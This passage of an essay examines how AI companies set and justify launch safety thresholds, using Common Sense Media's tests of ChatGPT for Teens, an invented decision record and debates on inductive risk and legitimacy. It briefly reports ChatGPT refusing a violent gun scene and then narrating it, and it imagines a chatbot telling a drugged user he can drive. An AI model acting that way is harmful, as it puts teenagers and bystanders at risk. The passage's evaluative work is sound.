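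For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers ran the same prompts on teen accounts before and after the August launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers checked each reply for a hotline, a referral to a professional or some other medical resource.

The share of those 201 prompts that got any such resource fell from 77% before the launch to 74% after it. The share of replies that included hotlines fell from 33% to 23%, and on depression alone it fell from 63% to 3%. ChatGPT mostly avoided harmful help, such as methods of self-harm, and reviewers judged much of its crisis advice clinically sound. But it missed Common Sense Media's 95% threshold for referrals on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania. The group treats such a failure as disqualifying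 under its child-safety principle, regardless of good results elsewhere.

In a separate test of parent alerts, testers used new accounts to play four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of these conversations triggered an alert, while accounts the group had used for weeks triggered four in total. The group concluded that alerts depended more on a teenager's history than on the seriousness of one conversation.

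OpenAI replied that most of this testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). (OpenAI is one of the companies that fund Common Sense Media, according to the same story.) OpenAI had told the group that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and updated its help page to say so. The group checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion.

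OpenAI's objection is a good one, but it doesn't affect the findings on referrals, which need no link to a parent. The accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, so either explanation fits them. The new accounts linked for longer than three hours support Common Sense Media's explanation if the conversations took place more than three hours after linking, but the group doesn't report how many of these accounts there were. Repeating the test on accounts linked for several days would probably settle which explanation is right.

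Some of the remaining disagreement is about whether the product met OpenAI's standard, and some is about whether the standard was good enough:

| Feature | OpenAI's standard | What testers found | What is in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent role-play | None in the first person, even if it isn't graphic | ChatGPT refused a scene with a gun, then narrated it | Whether the product met the standard; here it didn't |
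| Study Hours | Study Mode is on by default at chosen times | A student can delete a tag and get the full answer | The standard: a default or a lock |
| Crisis referrals | Extra care, with no published pass mark | 74% of replies gave a resource | The standard: OpenAI never promised 95% |
| Parent alerts | Alerts in "limited high-risk situations" | None on the new accounts | Both |

The dispute over referrals also depends on what counts as a referral. After the launch, 94% of replies to the 201 prompts encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult, up from 87%. If that advice counted, the overall score would be at least 94% instead of 74%, almost enough to pass. There is a good reason not to count it, since one of the group's invented teenagers, a suicidal 14-year-old, lives with an abusive father, and "talk to an adult you trust" may not help her much. Still, OpenAI could accept all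 of the group's measurements and reject its verdict.

Parents may hear a stronger promise than the one OpenAI made. In Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says parents will expect the chatbot to warn them when their child is in trouble. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems make mistakes (TechRepublic, *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*), but parents can't tell from that how often. The company should have published what triggers an alert and how many it expected to miss. It also announced alerts for eating disorders in August but didn't switch them on until September 10, so parents could have been relying on them for three weeks before they worked.

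Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. But teenagers could register as adults, and when testers did so, the teen protections never came on, even after about 1,000 prompts over seven days. The group therefore proposes treating all users as minors until they prove they are adults, which would protect more teenagers but make every adult prove their age.

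### Launching over objections

If the parties agree on the facts but still can't agree on a tolerable level of harm, someone has to be overruled. A company can reasonably overrule an objection if it can reverse the launch, it has tried easier compromises, and the objectors aren't the only people who bear the risk. It should then publish the objection in the objectors' own words. OpenAI's wellbeing council objected unanimously, but the public learned of the objection from a newspaper.

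People who never use the product need particular attention, because no trial or consent form protects them. If an attacker uses Astra to break into a hospital, the patients didn't choose the risk. If the chatbot reassures a user that he is fit to drive after taking MDMA, he may hit a cyclist who didn't choose the risk either. Restricting the launch to informed adults makes such accidents rarer but doesn't reduce the harm to the cyclist when one happens. The company should set a separate limit for harm to outsiders and appoint someone to argue for them, since they are unlikely to be on the panel.

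### The decision record

Before launch, the company should write down what it decided, what it rejected, who objected and what would change its mind. It should do this while the launch is still in doubt, because people remember their reasons differently once they know the result. Two pages are probably enough. Suppose the parties have now given separate tolerances for different kinds of reply, as the earlier test results suggested they should. The invented company's record could look like this:

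| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Launch for 90 days to 5,000 adults in one country who have shown identification, with the dose checker on. The chief executive decides. |
| Options rejected | Full launch, because tests can't rule out 4 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. Delay, because more scripted tests wouldn't show how real users behave. Removing drug advice, because users may get worse advice elsewhere. |
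| Thresholds and reasons | Replies that could kill someone: fewer than 1 per 10,000, the highest rate all five parties accept. Other harmful replies: fewer than 10, the median. Refusals: at most 5% of lawful questions, so that the chatbot can't pass by refusing. |
| Objection from the child-safety group | The company hasn't shown that the chatbot meets the limit of 1, and is using the public to find out. |
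| Objection from the civil-liberties group | Showing identification attaches a name to private conversations. |
| Objection from the lawyers | A limited launch looks like an admission of danger. |
| Evidence for a wider launch | Raters find no more than one potentially fatal reply in 60,000 real conversations, and the other two limits hold. |
| Evidence for stopping | A death or hospital stay that the clinicians connect to a reply, or proof that minors are getting in. |
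| Review date | Day 90, or within two days of any evidence for stopping. Approval lapses unless the chief executive renews it. |

The 60,000 conversations include 12 from each user, and every user has agreed to let raters read them. If the raters find one potentially fatal reply, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.8 per 10,000. If they find two, the upper limit is about 1.05, and the chatbot narrowly fails the criterion. These limits assume that failures are independent, which may not be true because a single troubled user could produce several. The company no longer needs the earlier safety margin for differences between tests and real use, because these conversations come from real use. It would still need a margin if the next group of users might be more vulnerable.

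The child-safety group's objection deserves a serious answer. If each user has one conversation a day, the trial will include 450,000 conversations. At a rate of exactly 1 potentially fatal reply per 10,000 conversations, users would get 45 such replies. A launch to five million people would produce 45,000 over the same period, which is the argument for starting small, but the trial would still put some users at risk. The company should tell participants about the 45 expected replies and have clinicians on call.

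The company should also plan for an unclear result. Even a chatbot that gives potentially fatal replies at half the permitted rate would have only about a 20% chance of giving one or none in 60,000 conversations. If the result is unclear, the product team will want to call the trial a success and the child-safety group will call it a failure. If the company commits in writing beforehand to extend the trial at the same size, neither group can claim that the result proves its case.

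Some events should trigger a review before day 90 even if nobody has been harmed. They include a new underlying model, a new group of users, a change in the law, and the discovery that a safeguard doesn't work as the company thought. The three-hour delay in ChatGPT's parent alerts would be one such discovery.

### Revising a threshold honestly

A company sometimes has good reasons to change a threshold after testing. A new study might show that bad replies lead to hospital visits less often than anyone thought, or clinicians might notice that a test counts sensible replies as failures. But a company that simply wants to launch can give the same reasons. The difference often shows in whether the company applies the change to results it likes as well as those it doesn't.

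Suppose a new version of the chatbot gives a crisis referral in 940 of 1,000 test conversations and misses the 95% threshold. The product team finds that in 15 of the 60 failures, the scripted user had already called a crisis line. A referral was pointless there, and the clinicians agree that such conversations shouldn't count. Without those 15, the score is 940 out of 985, or 95.4%, and the chatbot passes. But the test also contains 100 conversations in which the user had already called and the chatbot gave a referral anyway. If the company removes those too, the score is 840 out of 885, or 94.9%, and the chatbot fails. The reason for the change was sound, but the product team applied it only to the failures.

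A revision to the acceptance rule is easier to trust if someone proposed it before seeing the score, and if the person who approves it doesn't need the product to launch. The company can still revise the rule after seeing the result, but it should then test the product again on new conversations and publish the result under both the old rule and the new one.

Past decisions can also help show whether a revision is honest. If the company lowers its minimum for crisis referrals from 95% to 93%, it should look again at any earlier version that it held back at 94%. If it has no interest in doing so, the new minimum was probably meant for one product. Over several years, honest revisions should sometimes make a launch harder. OpenAI tightened some rules after the Hugging Face breach, when it held back large training runs until it had set stricter security requirements. Its rewritten framework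 will be a better test because, once OpenAI publishes it, outsiders can ask whether the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would pass.

Assessors change their standards as well. Common Sense Media added its tests for the most severe harms after it first rated ChatGPT in 2025. It discloses this and warns readers not to use the difference between the two assessments to measure how the product changed. A developer that revises a threshold should give its users the same warning, especially when the new score looks better.

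## Whether any threshold imposes one group's values

A company can revise its thresholds scrupulously and still face the complaint that they were never neutral. Suppose the invented company announces that its chatbot passed, with fewer than one potentially fatal reply per 10,000 conversations and refusals of less than 5% of lawful questions. Before anyone ran a test, somebody had to decide that refusals count as harm but making drug use look normal doesn't, that the chatbot should be compared with a web search instead of a nurse, whose labels to use, and what rate was tolerable. Each choice settled a moral dispute in someone's favor. Because the results are reported as numbers, people on the losing side of those disputes seem to be objecting to arithmetic when they are objecting to the moral choices behind it.

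This criticism combines three claims: that thresholds contain value judgments, that companies hide those judgments, and that companies have no right to impose them. The claims need separate answers because a threshold could contain value judgments that everyone can see and that the right people made.

### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even judging whether something passed a test involves values. No amount of testing proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas gives two examples in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty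 people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns the argument into a sample size. Suppose an unsafe chatbot gives 10 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations and a safe one gives 5. If launching an unsafe chatbot is *L* times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the company should launch only when the odds that the chatbot is unsafe are 1/*L* or lower. If the odds before testing are *O*, the test has to multiply them by no more than

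1 ÷ (*L* × *O*).

Each conversation without a harmful reply lowers the odds a little. Starting from even odds, three of the parties might need these tests (the ratios are invented):

| Party | How much worse is an unsafe launch than a needless delay? | Conversations needed, with no harmful replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product team | 2 times | 1,386 |
| Clinicians | 10 times | 4,602 |
| Child-safety group | 100 times | 9,204 |

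After 5,000 conversations without a harmful reply, the product team and the clinicians would launch and the child-safety group would not, even if all three agreed on every label. Someone who thought a needless delay was as bad as an unsafe launch could release the chatbot without testing it.

Some philosophers think scientists can avoid these judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes Isaac Levi's reply that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference, such as a 5% significance level, and don't have to weigh the consequences each time. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that science can set its standards of evidence without social values, and that using them encourages wishful thinking. Wishful thinking is a real danger in launch decisions, because a product team that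 badly wants to launch will judge delay to be very harmful.

But they also distinguish judging evidence from deciding what to do, and a launch is a decision of the second kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says Rudner's argument holds for applied science, though not necessarily for fundamental research. A 95% confidence level may be a good convention for a journal, but a company that uses it to decide whether to release a chatbot has still chosen how much risk of error to accept.

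Refuting the claim that thresholds contain values would require deriving a tolerable rate of mistakes without assuming anything about how bad those mistakes are. Comparing two versions of a product comes closest to this. If a new version gives fewer harmful replies of every kind and also refuses fewer lawful questions, all five parties can prefer it to the old one, though they could still disagree about whether it is good enough to launch.

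### Could testers just report the odds?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought Rudner had misunderstood the scientist's job. If tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus, the evidence might be strong enough to justify giving it to a monkey but not to a child. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch makes one decision for both the vet and the doctor, and may serve one of them badly. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let each of them decide.

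If the chatbot's testers start from even odds and consider only the two possible rates, they could report a 7.6% chance that it is unsafe after 5,000 conversations without a harmful reply. A hospital might then keep it away from patients while a publisher offers it to novelists. Jeffrey's approach works well when buyers decide separately and bear the consequences themselves, but much less well for a public launch, where the company makes one decision that affects everybody. Those affected could include a fifteen-year-old who gives a false birth date and won't look up the odds, or a cyclist hit by a drugged driver, who had no chance to look them up.

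Jeffrey wanted to move value judgments from the scientist to the person who acts. He didn't claim that anyone could make the final decision without them. His reply may therefore clear the testers of imposing their values, but not whoever sets the launch threshold.

Even the testers make some value judgments. Douglas describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats different doses of dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three other groups reexamined the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. One of these reviews, an industry-sponsored one, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. When a slide is unclear, a pathologist must risk either needless regulation by calling it cancerous or people's health by calling it healthy. A rater judging a borderline reply about MDMA faces the same kind of choice,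 and the raters' labels determine the probability that the testers report.

Testers can report their uncertainty about the labels, but they then have to judge whether that estimate is reliable enough. Rudner had already made this objection, and Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he listed the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

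In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) finds a similar problem in how developers build classifiers, such as models that sort patients by whether they have cancer. Training minimizes a weighted total of mistakes, so the developer has to decide how much weight each kind gets. If the invented company trains a grader to treat a missed harmful reply as ten times worse than a false alarm, the grader will tend to flag more replies than one that treats the two mistakes equally, and the same chatbot will then look more dangerous.

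The way testers have to report a result can also require a value judgment. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering how they must communicate their findings. If the chief executive's summary allows only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, a tester has to decide which word fits 7.6%.

Jeffrey's advice is limited but still worth following. Testers should report the odds and how they change with each party's labels and its view of how bad each outcome would be. If the chatbot passes under every party's values, choosing among them didn't affect the verdict, and the criticism is much weaker for that launch.

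### Complaints that pull in opposite directions

Critics who agree that thresholds contain values disagree about which values are the problem. People who work on discrimination object that criteria about weapons and cyberattacks guard against disasters that may never happen while neglecting harm that is happening now. A hiring model that ranks women lower can harm thousands of applicants without killing anyone or causing a dramatic incident. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds for toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as for weapons and cyberattacks. The usual defense of putting catastrophe first is that a company can correct discrimination later but can't undo a pandemic. That is a good reason to set stricter limits on catastrophic risks, but not to leave discrimination without any limit.

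Free-speech advocates worry about the thresholds that would satisfy those critics. They argue that a limit on offensive replies lets the most easily offended people decide what everyone else can read. Unpopular opinions are likely to be blocked first, followed by honest discussion of sex or addiction.

People outside the West have a different complaint, that a company in California decides how they may discuss sex, alcohol and religion. Governments increasingly treat reliance on foreign-trained models as a question of digital sovereignty (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026, *GYROval*), and some fund national models instead. But local norms also reflect some people's values more than others'. A gay teenager in a country that punishes homosexuality, for example, may be safer under the foreign company's rules than under his government's.

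Some clinicians who treat addiction would say that an AI system's caution is easiest on people who have other sources of help. A refusal does little harm to a user who can phone a doctor, but it may do great harm to one who is afraid to tell anyone about his drug use. A company that hears mainly from users with other help will underestimate the harm its refusals do.

The last complaint is about power, and it applies to any threshold. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) distinguishes the people who decide about a risk from those who benefit from it and those exposed to it. People who are exposed but can't decide depend on those who can, and risk being dominated by them. The paper also separates harms from wrongs, since a reckless driver may do wrong without hitting anyone. By the same reasoning, a launch that injures nobody could still wrong people if the company exposed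 them to a serious risk without giving them a say.

No single threshold can satisfy all these critics. A stricter limit on toxic replies would please some campaigners against discrimination but alarm free-speech advocates, and it might make the chatbot refuse to help more people who need frank advice. A complaint from one side therefore doesn't show that the threshold should move the way that side wants.

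### Whose values the models reflect

The complaint about Western norms is easier to test than most. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) gave ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey. They asked each question 20 times, took each model's most common answer, and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The main comparison included only questions that every model answered. A score of 1 would mean a person and a model gave identical answers.

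The models' answers were closer to those of people with more money and education. They matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09, or nearly one step on a question with ten possible answers. Of all the social groups in the study, Muslims were furthest from the models, about a third of a step further than average. These differences are modest, though they mostly favor people who already have more influence. One exception is that people living on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than city dwellers were.

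Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain some of the differences, because most models refuse to answer them or answer in favor of equal rights. Whether that counts as bias depends on what one thinks of equal rights. The survey can measure how far a model's answers are from a conservative believer's, but it can't establish which of them should change.

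A high score may partly reflect a reluctance to commit, since the two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale. All the prompts were in English. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models choices between two legitimate courses of action and found that scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale with changes in framing, such as the model's role or the topic. The models' ranking stayed broadly stable, so comparing how traditional two models are is safer than saying how traditional either one is. Didenko and colleagues also cite a study in which models' stated values only weakly predicted how they behaved in a donation task.

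This evidence relates to launch thresholds only indirectly. Models' values affect a threshold mainly when a company uses models to grade replies or lets training determine which replies look normal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training on average human preferences may look democratic but obscures legitimate differences between groups.

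There is less evidence about whose values safety policies reflect, and it is mixed. AILuminate's rating guidelines follow US cultural norms, while participants in OpenAI's 19-country exercise mostly agreed with its Model Spec.

### Are the values hidden?

Douglas observes that scientific papers usually describe what the researchers did but not what else they might have done. Launch reports tend to leave out the alternatives too. OpenAI hasn't published a number for its safety bar, and the US government's framework for testing advanced models is secret, so it is fair to accuse both of hiding values.

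Values can also be hard to see when a company consults widely. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that AI systems define what counts as a harm, a benefit or valid evidence, and that even methods meant to include diverse views can fix these categories before the people affected have any standing. The invented company could survey 10,000 people about its eight clauses and never learn that users in recovery most fear the chatbot bringing up an old conversation about drugs, because no clause mentions it.

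Organizations often hide the values behind their thresholds, but they don't have to. China's standard states its pass rates, and the Youth AI Safety Institute explains why it chose 95%. A useful test of openness is whether an outsider could recalculate the verdict using different values. The outsider would need the labels, the raters' groups, the baseline, the limits and the reasons for them. Where private conversations make full publication impossible, an independent auditor could do the recalculation. A company that passes this test isn't hiding its values, though those values may still be bad.

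### Does the company have the right to decide?

Openness alone doesn't give a company the right to impose a risk. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on research into regulation to argue that companies lack independence, are relatively weak on "normative expertise", and don't generally represent people beyond their economic stakeholders. Newman and colleagues make a similar case by comparing AI with food and medicines. These are strong arguments against a company deciding alone, but weaker ones against a company that has to explain itself to someone who can overrule it.

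One reply to the charge of imposing values is that people with very different moral views condemn some of the same harms. Hardly anyone defends a chatbot that encourages a child to kill herself. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. It also discusses the objection that this floor reflects a particular culture. Lawfulness seems the most vulnerable to that objection, since some governments punish conduct that others protect.

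Even a floor that everyone accepted wouldn't determine the numerical thresholds, such as how often a chatbot may violate it by mistake. The floor would be more useful for choosing gates.

Another reply is that having no threshold also favors someone, as does waiting until nobody objects. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dropping thresholds would make the decision neutral, but it doesn't justify any particular threshold.

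The best reply is that a fair procedure can justify a result that some people reject, much as a losing candidate can accept an election. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a version of this idea in the late 1990s for health insurers deciding which treatments to cover. Patients and doctors couldn't agree on principles for rationing, so Daniels and Sabin asked what would make a decision legitimate anyway. They called their answer "accountability for reasonableness". It has four conditions, which the invented company could apply like this:

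| Condition | What it requires | For the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public reasons | People can see the decision and the reasons for it. | The company publishes the limit of 1 potentially fatal reply per 10,000 and explains why it didn't choose 0 or 10. |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people would accept that the reasons bear on the problem. | "Adults will get safer advice" qualifies. "We need the revenue this quarter" doesn't. |
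| Appeal | People can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it. | A parents' group submits evidence about false birth dates and gets a written answer within 30 days. |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the decision maker meets the other conditions. | An outside auditor can hold an update if the company ignores an appeal. |

These conditions require the company to give reasons that the child-safety group can recognize as relevant, even if the group dislikes the result, and to change its mind if the group shows that a reason is wrong.

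One objection is that fair procedures embody values too. Someone has to decide who is "fair-minded", and the company may not count a parent's religious reason for opposing friendly talk about drugs. Written appeals favor organizations with lawyers and time. A short deadline helps the product team, while a long one that suspends the launch helps anyone who wants to delay it.

The comparison with health insurance is also imperfect, because members of an insurance plan share a limited budget, and refusing to pay for one treatment can leave money for another member's care. The cyclist has no such arrangement with the chatbot's users and does not benefit from the better advice they get. He could reasonably ask for stronger protection than an insurer owes its members.

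Still, people who can't agree on a tolerable number of overdoses may well agree that a company should give its reasons and listen to those it overrules. That much agreement is enough to start a procedure. But following the procedure can't justify every result, because a well-run process could still approve something monstrous. The parties should therefore keep a few launch requirements that no ordinary majority can remove.

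Technology might bring more people into such a procedure. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tested AI agents that represent different human perspectives when drafting policy. In a simplified version with 746 people, participants preferred the agents to a process that used a single AI. This doesn't show that they would prefer the agents to a panel of people, and the paper recommends using agents to extend human participation, not replace it. An agent could warn the invented company that parents will object to a rule, but it couldn't accept a risk on their behalf.

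The strength of the charge that a threshold is illegitimate therefore depends on how the company chose it. The charge is strong if the decision makers profit from the launch, the people exposed to the risk have no say, and nobody outside can make the company reconsider. It would be much weaker if affected people helped to choose the criteria, appeals sometimes changed them, and the losing side still accepted the company's right to decide. If the child-safety group gets a courteous hearing on several products but always loses, it has good reason to suspect that the procedure still imposes the product team's values.
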